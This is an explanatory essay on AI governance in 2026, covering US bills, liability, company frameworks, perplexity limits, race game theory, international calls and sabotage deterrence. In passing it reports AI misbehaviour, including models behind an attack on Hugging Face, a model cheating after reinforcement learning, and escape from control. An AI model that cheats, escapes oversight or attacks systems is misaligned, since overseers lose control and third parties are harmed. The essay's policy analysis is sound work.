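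An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and they stayed off the market until July 1. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

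These events show that a government can stop an AI company quickly. However, export law exists to keep technology from foreigners, and it contains no test of whether a model is safe. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed basic open questions, including how reviews would work and what counts as a frontier model. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. If the criteria are secret, developers can't prepare the right evidence, and the public can't tell a safety decision from a political one.

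Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make licensing a legal requirement for advanced AI models. Independent organisations would test each model, and its developer would need approval before releasing it. Schiff introduced the bill on December 3, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he had earlier praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies.

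A licence for release would protect people from a dangerous product, but it would do much less about a system that escaped during testing or spent a year improving its successors inside the company. To address those risks, governments would have to license training or internal use. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has called for licensing together with a halt to recursive self-improvement. Unlike licensing, the halt would act directly on the feedback loop, but it would be as hard to define as the halt in Casar's "skinny bill".

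The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 approaches licensing in stages. The Department of Energy would test advanced systems and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The bill's text on congress.wiki calls for lessons from the tests about self-replication, scheming and automated AI development, and for recommendations on licensing. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomes the inclusion of options as far-reaching as nationalising AI development. This sequence seemed sensible in 2025 because legislators would learn from the tests before choosing rules, but it now looks slow.

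### The FRONTIER Act and emergency orders

A law can let companies go ahead without permission but give officials the power to step in. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach, and its history shows how quickly opinion in Congress has changed.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state AI laws for three years. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework yet, but that as written, the override made it worse than nothing.

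On July 23 the sponsors introduced its core as a separate bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as a national, risk-based framework. The bill included a register of developers and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that an incident would count even if it caused no harm, and this rule would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

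The July bill's emergency power was stronger than the rest of it. The FAI, a technology policy group, explains that the secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. The section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The secretary issues an order because a catastrophe is imminent.
2. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order.
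3. Either side can take the dispute to a federal court in Washington, and then to the appeals court there.
4. A developer that disobeys pays up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience is a crime.

A month-long violation could thus cost $300 million. The procedure is fairer than the improvised use of export controls, but it helps only if officials learn of the danger in time. OpenAI itself didn't investigate until about a week after the attack on Hugging Face.

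ARI objected that the bill left ordinary decisions about releasing dangerous models to their developers. The bill would also have overridden state laws immediately, although the private auditors meant to replace them would take years to set up. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. It still sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

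Another bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to build a "kill switch". The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported guaranteed shutdown. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the Republican chair of the House committee responsible for such bills also favours a kill switch.

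A tested shutdown procedure would be cheap and useful against a model running in its owner's data centres, but it would not shut down copies that had escaped. Requiring one is therefore worthwhile, though it can't replace rules that keep an uncontrollable superintelligence from arising.

### Evaluators inside companies and limits on growth

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have drafted the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three major bills with a Republican sponsor (Maloy). Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the secretary of commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Companies would face civil penalties, and states could adopt stricter rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer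 Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

Testing before internal use closes the gap in MONITOR and the EU Act. It might have caught the models behind the July attack, but evaluators would still have to find the bad behaviour in tests, which Anthropic failed to do with Mythos 5.

The draft is also the first bill to address the pace of AI progress. CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or to limit what they put into development. It could also require a certain amount of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

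Enforcing a limit on how fast AI models improve requires measuring their rate of improvement, and the existing measures are poor. Suppose CAISI ordered Anthropic to improve its models no faster than it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's estimates of how far the company now exceeds that pace range from 10 to 190 percent, and in court the company would choose the lowest. It could also keep its best model out of the tests.

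Limits on inputs are easier to check. For example, a regulator could cap the share of a company's computing that AI agents may use for AI research, and verify compliance from the company's records. As the agents became more efficient, the same cap would allow more research, so officials would need to revise it often.

A more modest proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would require CAISI to track the extent to which AI systems research and develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. Monitoring alone wouldn't slow AI's growth, but officials can't enforce a limit on that growth until they can measure it.

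### Liability and the courts

Liability law makes whoever causes harm pay for it. The SAFE AI draft would hold developers responsible when their models take unintended actions against third parties, such as breaking into another company's servers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have also discussed a duty of care for AI companies, which would let victims or regulators ask whether a company had been reasonably careful.

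The prospect of paying damages can change what a company does before any harm occurs. Suppose a $50 million precaution would lower the risk of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. It prevents an expected loss of $100 million, so a company that would have to pay for the whole accident should buy it. But a company with only $3 billion can't lose more than that, so the precaution is worth just $30 million to it. The larger the disaster, the more of the cost falls on other people, and the threat of a lawsuit gives a company no additional reason to prevent human extinction.

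In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in which courts would add punitive damages when a small accident showed that a company had risked a disaster too large for it to pay for. If an incident like July's had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion disaster, its expected cost was $100 million, and the court would charge the company that much on top of the actual damage. Near misses would then give companies a financial reason to be cautious. The probability would be hard to estimate, because judges would have to rely on the same disputed expert guesses as everyone else.

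Some campaigners want courts to act before harm occurs. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, Claims Journal reported. Relying on California's laws against unfair business practices, they asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They cite as evidence warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

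A court order could stop development before a superintelligence existed, which no state law in force allows. But a judge would have to interpret a consumer protection statute broadly enough to cover the possible end of humanity, and would probably be reluctant to halt a major industry without instructions from a legislature. The case may achieve more by forcing companies to hand over internal documents, if it reaches that stage.

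### What companies promise

Companies wrote their own safety frameworks long before these bills. In a framework, a company lists dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, and states what it will do when a model reaches one. Usually it promises better security or stronger safeguards, and it promises to stop only at the highest thresholds.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "high" threshold if it helps each researcher about as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, and OpenAI must then tighten its security. It reaches the "critical" threshold if it fully automates research or leads to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that comparable progress took in 2024. OpenAI promised to halt further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also reserved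 the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protection.

Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold, which is only about double the old pace, so the same acceleration can count as an emergency at one company and not at another. Each of the two companies decides whether it has reached its own threshold and whether its response is good enough. California's law can penalize a company for breaking its published framework, but not for publishing one that requires too little.

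Companies also try to shape the law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. Even a company that worries about superintelligence has a competitive reason to avoid strict rules, though that reason should be weaker when the rules bind its rivals equally.

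### A shared limit on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, giving human control as a reason. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that companies would agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

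The limits need a measure that works for every company. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity eight days earlier. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over n tokens

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

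A lower score means better prediction. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, the scores of OpenAI's models have fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. If these scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37 to 45 percent. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text. He expects further transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.7, or a probability close to 50 percent.

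A perplexity limit has an advantage over a compute threshold because more efficient training doesn't loosen it. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls perplexity "directionally much better than just compute".

Companies can't directly compare their present scores, though. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with log probabilities that add up to −1,040. A model that splits the text into 1,300 tokens scores 0.80, while one that splits it into 1,600 scores 0.65 and appears to have passed the level at which Pachocki expects transformative abilities. Dividing by the number of letters instead would solve this problem.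 Companies would also need to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

Kaplan's objections in December are harder to answer. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. After a model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks. This can make the model much better at programming or hacking without improving its predictions. A company at the perplexity limit could therefore stop improving prediction, put all its computing power into reinforcement learning, and keep building more capable systems. That might make things worse, since reinforcement learning seems to have taught OpenAI's research model to cheat.

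The measure also suits Altman and Brockman's aim of limiting how far AI exceeds people badly, because people are poor at predicting tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) that even quite small models of that time did better than humans, so by this measure AI passed people years ago without any loss of control.

Pachocki asks for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan has offered to collaborate. A sudden drop in perplexity would be a good early warning that a new kind of model was coming, but perplexity would fail as the only limit in an agreement. Pachocki hasn't said where the first limit should be. He has suggested that it could be lifted after a concrete advance in people's ability to understand and monitor AI, such as a successor to reading a model's chain of thought.

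### Which rules would apply in time?

| Tool | Trigger | Power to stop development | Enforcement | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue over $500 million | None | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | None | Up to $1 million for a first violation | Starts January 2027 |
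| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | None | Annual outside audits | Starts January 2027, audits in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ operations, for models on the EU market | Can remove a model from the market | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | In force |
| US executive order | Release of the most advanced models | None in the order; officials used export controls | Unclear | In use, details secret |
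| MONITOR Act | Release | Can refuse a licence to release | No release without approval | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Can block dangerous models | July version: up to $10 million per violation per day | Revised bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal or external deployment | Can block models and limit growth | Civil penalties and liability | Discussion draft |
| California lawsuit | Alleged unfair business practices | A court could order a halt | Court order | Filed in November |
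| Company frameworks | The company's own thresholds | The company decides | State fines for breaking a published framework | In use |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Perplexity and other measures | Companies would promise to stop | None yet | Proposal |

The state and EU laws in force now or starting in January will almost certainly apply before a superintelligence exists. They would give the public earlier warning, and they make it more expensive for a company to ignore its own rules, but none lets an official stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally. The measures that could stop a company are bills that have not become law, a lawsuit that may fail, and promises that companies can revise.

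Timing is the main problem with the SAFE AI draft, as Hashim and colleagues point out. The power to issue emergency orders would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028, six months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. If algorithms keep improving at the recent rate, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall about fifteenfold over those 18 months.

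Even March 2027 is optimistic, because the present Congress ends on January 3 and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. The new Congress could change the order in which the measures start. Writing full safety standards may well take a year and a half, but companies could give CAISI's evaluators access to their internal models within weeks, as Anthropic and OpenAI have already done for outside investigators.

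## Can rival states and companies agree to hold back?

Even if Congress passed its strictest AI bill, the law wouldn't bind a company in China. Vinge objected in 1993 that a country that holds back hands the lead to one that doesn't, and cadets at West Point later put the same objection to Chalmers. Companies have this problem with one another too, but a government can solve it for them with a law that applies to them all, whereas nobody can pass a law over both the United States and China. American companies may even need a law to slow down together, because antitrust rules make it risky for competitors to agree to do so among themselves.

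### Two games

Economists describe situations like this with payoff tables. The numbers in this one are invented. The first number in each cell shows how good the result is for the United States, and the second shows how good it is for China.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and only 1 by holding back. So the United States should race whatever China does, and China should reason the same way. They end up with 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back doesn't solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise.

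The table assumes that the winner controls what it has built. Suppose instead that whoever builds a superintelligence loses control of it with probability p, and that everyone then gets 0. Every payoff that involves racing shrinks by a factor of 1 − p. At p = 50 percent the table becomes:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

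The United States now does best by holding back if China holds back, but it still does slightly better by racing if China races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer together but may each run off after a hare. Mutual restraint and an all-out race are both stable, and which one results depends on how much the two sides trust each other. With these numbers, each side should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other will.

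The first game turns into the second when 4(1 − p) falls below 3, which happens once p exceeds 25 percent. Just above that point, restraint takes a lot of trust. When p is 30 percent, each side must be at least 78 percent sure that the other will hold back, but when p is 80 percent, being 8 percent sure is enough.

The table treats losing control as only slightly worse than losing the race, which is hard to believe if losing control could kill everyone. With those payoffs, the world seems to be in a prisoner's dilemma, because most AI researchers put the risk well below 25 percent. If losing control is scored at −20 instead, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the risk reaches about 4 percent. A leader's choice therefore depends on both the odds of losing control and how much worse than defeat the leader thinks extinction would be.

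Both governments also have to see the danger. If one thinks p is close to zero, it will race, and the table shows that the other then does better by racing too, however frightened it is. The table may overstate that incentive, because it leaves out the possibility that a second racer makes a disaster more likely.

### When rivals know too much

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team in their model has some ability at building AI and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

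Suppose two teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses s, the other team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − 0.3. A team that considers defeat as bad as a disaster will do this whenever s is above 0.3. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. In general, the leader can afford

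s = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

where enmity is 1 if a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, and 0 if it thinks a rival's safe victory is as good as its own. If enmity falls to 0.3, the same leader can be completely safe. This is another reason to agree early on sharing the benefits, since a country that gets a share has less reason to fear defeat.

The surprising result concerns information. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and abilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the model gives these average risks:

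| What each team knows | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 33% |
| Both teams' abilities | 42% |

A team that knows nothing gains little by cutting safety, because ability will probably decide the race anyway. Once both teams know that they are close, a small cut is enough to win, and safety collapses. More competitors also raise the risk, which is 60 percent with five teams that know nothing.

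This is a problem for proposals to have governments test models and publish the results, because the results would show each side how close the race is. But the teams in the model can't make agreements. If they could, inspections that reveal a rival's ability might also show whether it is keeping its promise, which is what each side needs to know in a stag hunt. Still, the model suggests that countries should agree on limits before they share detailed comparisons, or at least at the same time.

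### What governments said in September 2026

After the summer's incidents, the companies asked for restraint before most governments did. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators full access. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the call, but Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears overblown, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products.

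On September 21, Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal to other leaders, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 22 leaders who signed it represent 20 countries, because two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission. Stubb's office gave the same count in its press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, called it a declaration by 22 countries led by Finland and Norway, but 22 is the number of leaders. By September 25 the number of countries had risen to 26, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

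The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The Call is not binding, specifies no threshold, and includes no demand for a ban or a slowdown.

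The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by September 22, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. It is easy for the signatories to ask for limits because most of the industry is in other countries, but they do have some influence. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes chip-making machines, and the European Union can close a large market.

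In his last speech to the General Assembly as UN secretary-general, on September 22, António Guterres urged leaders to regulate AI (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*). He called for "responsible pacing", according to Aguirre, and for a multilateral system of risk management with independent oversight (Global Times, 2026, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*). He pointed out that even Cold War rivals had accepted the need to manage a shared threat to their existence (정, 2026, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*).

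At the same meeting, President Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" and repeated his view that whoever masters the technology first wins (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He said the Department of Justice would watch AI closely instead (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*). After Amodei's essay, Trump had called the threat to humanity's existence a "hoax". Someone who believes this is playing the first game, in which racing is always best. For the United States to agree to hold back, Trump would probably first have to change his mind about the danger or be replaced by a different president. Whether the United States could trust China would matter only after that.

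The Security Council discussed the subject the next day at a meeting France had arranged. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can keep them aligned, monitored and safe. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman also said that decisions about AI "will require co-operation" at the international level, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

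The governments disagreed more than the executives did. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China also asked for more open-source cooperation and for public oversight of technology companies.

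China's stated position has been much friendlier to international rules than America's since at least July 2025, when its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. But China gives up little by supporting governance in general while the United States refuses, and it didn't sign the Call either. Its support for open-source AI would also make a later ban harder to enforce, because nobody can recall a model that people around the world have already downloaded. An American offer of mutual limits with inspections would be the best test of China's intentions.

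Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, were due to meet a few days after the UN session, and Roytburg reported that they were expected to discuss AI. Since then, smaller groups have gone further than the UN. On November 9, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, which names loss of control as a risk, and independent evaluation overseen by national authorities. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign.

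Three days later, Britain and Norway agreed in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to cooperate on subjects including AI security and international governance. Stanciuc reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

### Four attempts at restraint

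The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) compares competition over AI with the nuclear arms race. The first attempt to prevent that race failed. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States, which had the only bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. It was also building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

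Baruch's plan required the weaker side to stop at once in exchange for a promise about the future. China would see a freeze on AI as a similar deal if American companies were ahead. An agreement in which both sides make concessions in small, matching steps has a better chance, because neither has to trust the other completely at the start.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did much better. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine do today. Both superpowers wanted the treaty. Countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons got help with nuclear energy, and many already had a nuclear ally to protect them. Inspectors check compliance, though they did not discover the scale of Iraq's secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War.

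But the treaty let five countries keep their weapons, while a ban on superintelligence would have to bind the leaders in AI most of all. The treaty is still evidence that two dominant powers can get most of the world to accept a rule once they agree on it themselves. Reaching that first agreement is the hard part, and the treaty doesn't show how to do it.

Scientists have also restrained themselves. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. Laboratories seem to have complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

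This worked partly because few laboratories could do the experiments and most of them depended on public money, so funding agencies could enforce the rules. Nobody was yet making large profits from the work, and the pause lasted only months. In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, Berg warned that once corporate scientists dominate a field, it is too late for this approach. Corporate scientists already dominate AI. The support for Amodei's essay shows that some companies would like a pause, but they are asking governments to arrange it.

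Talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, show how slow the usual diplomatic route can be. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft the rules, and governments still haven't decided whether they will be binding. If talks on superintelligence began in 2026 and also took 13 years, they would end in 2039. The weapons talks have been slow partly because the forum works by consensus, so any country can hold up the rest. Armies also want these weapons now, and governments disagree about how much human involvement makes a weapon acceptable.

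Superintelligence has most of the features that delayed the weapons talks and few of those that helped at Asilomar. The one big advantage for reaching an agreement is that few companies can make the chips it would need. Small agreements between the leading powers are also possible. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to give anything up, but in a stag hunt even a minor promise can be useful if each side can see that the other keeps it.

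### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed that states restrain one another through threats rather than trust. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, because they would be in danger whether that state controlled the superintelligence or lost control of it. They would begin with spying, go on to covert interference with training and open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres if nothing else worked.

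In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 4 and holding back together is worth 3. If rivals would stop a lone racer with probability k and leave it with 0, the expected value of racing alone falls to 4(1 − k), which is less than 3 when k is above 25 percent. A country that expects its rivals to hold back then does better by holding back too, even if its leader thinks the risk of losing control is a hoax. The leader only has to believe that rivals can see what the country is doing and would act to stop it.

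The first difficulty is detecting what rivals are doing, as Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't show that the AI inside has begun to improve itself. If software efficiency doubled every two weeks and a spy agency needed twelve weeks to confirm the self-improvement, the software would be 64 times as efficient by then.

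A state that suffers a nuclear attack knows that it has happened and can retaliate afterwards. Deterring a rival's AI project through sabotage is harder in this respect, because governments must act on guesses before the danger is obvious. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs clearer red lines, set early enough for rivals to respond.

The record of sabotage is also mixed. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger and more secret weapons programme. The computer worm Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. Neither Iraq nor Iran could strike back with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China could if someone bombed their data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to lower this risk by making the steps of escalation clear in advance and putting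 data centres far from cities.

The argument for MAIM is right that a state won't stand by if it thinks a rival's project threatens its survival. But without an agreement, MAIM requires rivals to judge each other's secret research correctly for years, and a serious mistake could start a war. MAIM would work better as a backup to a treaty, as in MIRI's draft, because inspectors would already know where the chips were and both sides would have agreed on what counts as a violation.

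### The danger of a strong enforcer

A body powerful enough to stop anyone from building a superintelligence might itself be hard to restrain. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argued that if a technology let small groups destroy civilisation, preventing this might require extremely effective policing and global governance. He accepted that the same powers could help a despot. The economist Bryan Caplan, by contrast, feared in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that worry about global disasters would lead people to accept a world government, which could become a permanent tyranny because people would have no freer country to compare it with or escape to.

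An AI inspectorate's powers would be particularly tempting to abuse. If it kept a register of every advanced chip and could switch the chips off, whoever took control of it would have most of what is needed to build a superintelligence and could stop everyone else from building one. If governments later allowed one joint project, its directors might gain the decisive advantage that the ban was meant to keep any single country from gaining. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that the concentration of power is a major threat, alongside loss of control.

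An AI agency could reduce this danger by working like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can send inspectors into nuclear sites but has no army and can't punish anyone. It reports to governments, which decide what to do, and few people worry that it will take over the world. The AI agency could likewise have no large computers of its own, and its inspectors could come from rival countries and watch one another.

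The drawback is that governments must then agree to act, and a powerful government can protect itself or its allies. The 1946 dispute over the veto was about this problem, and no design avoids it completely. Vetoes make an agency less dangerous but slower to stop a country that cheats. A ban that expires unless governments renew it is easier to end if it becomes oppressive, but a country that wants to cheat can prepare for the expiry date.

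Enforcers need much less power while a dangerous project requires thousands of specialised chips than they would if it could run on home computers. So people who fear tyranny more than superintelligence also have a reason to prefer early limits to late ones. But they can fairly ask what inspectors would do once watching chips was no longer enough, and a treaty should settle that before anyone signs it.
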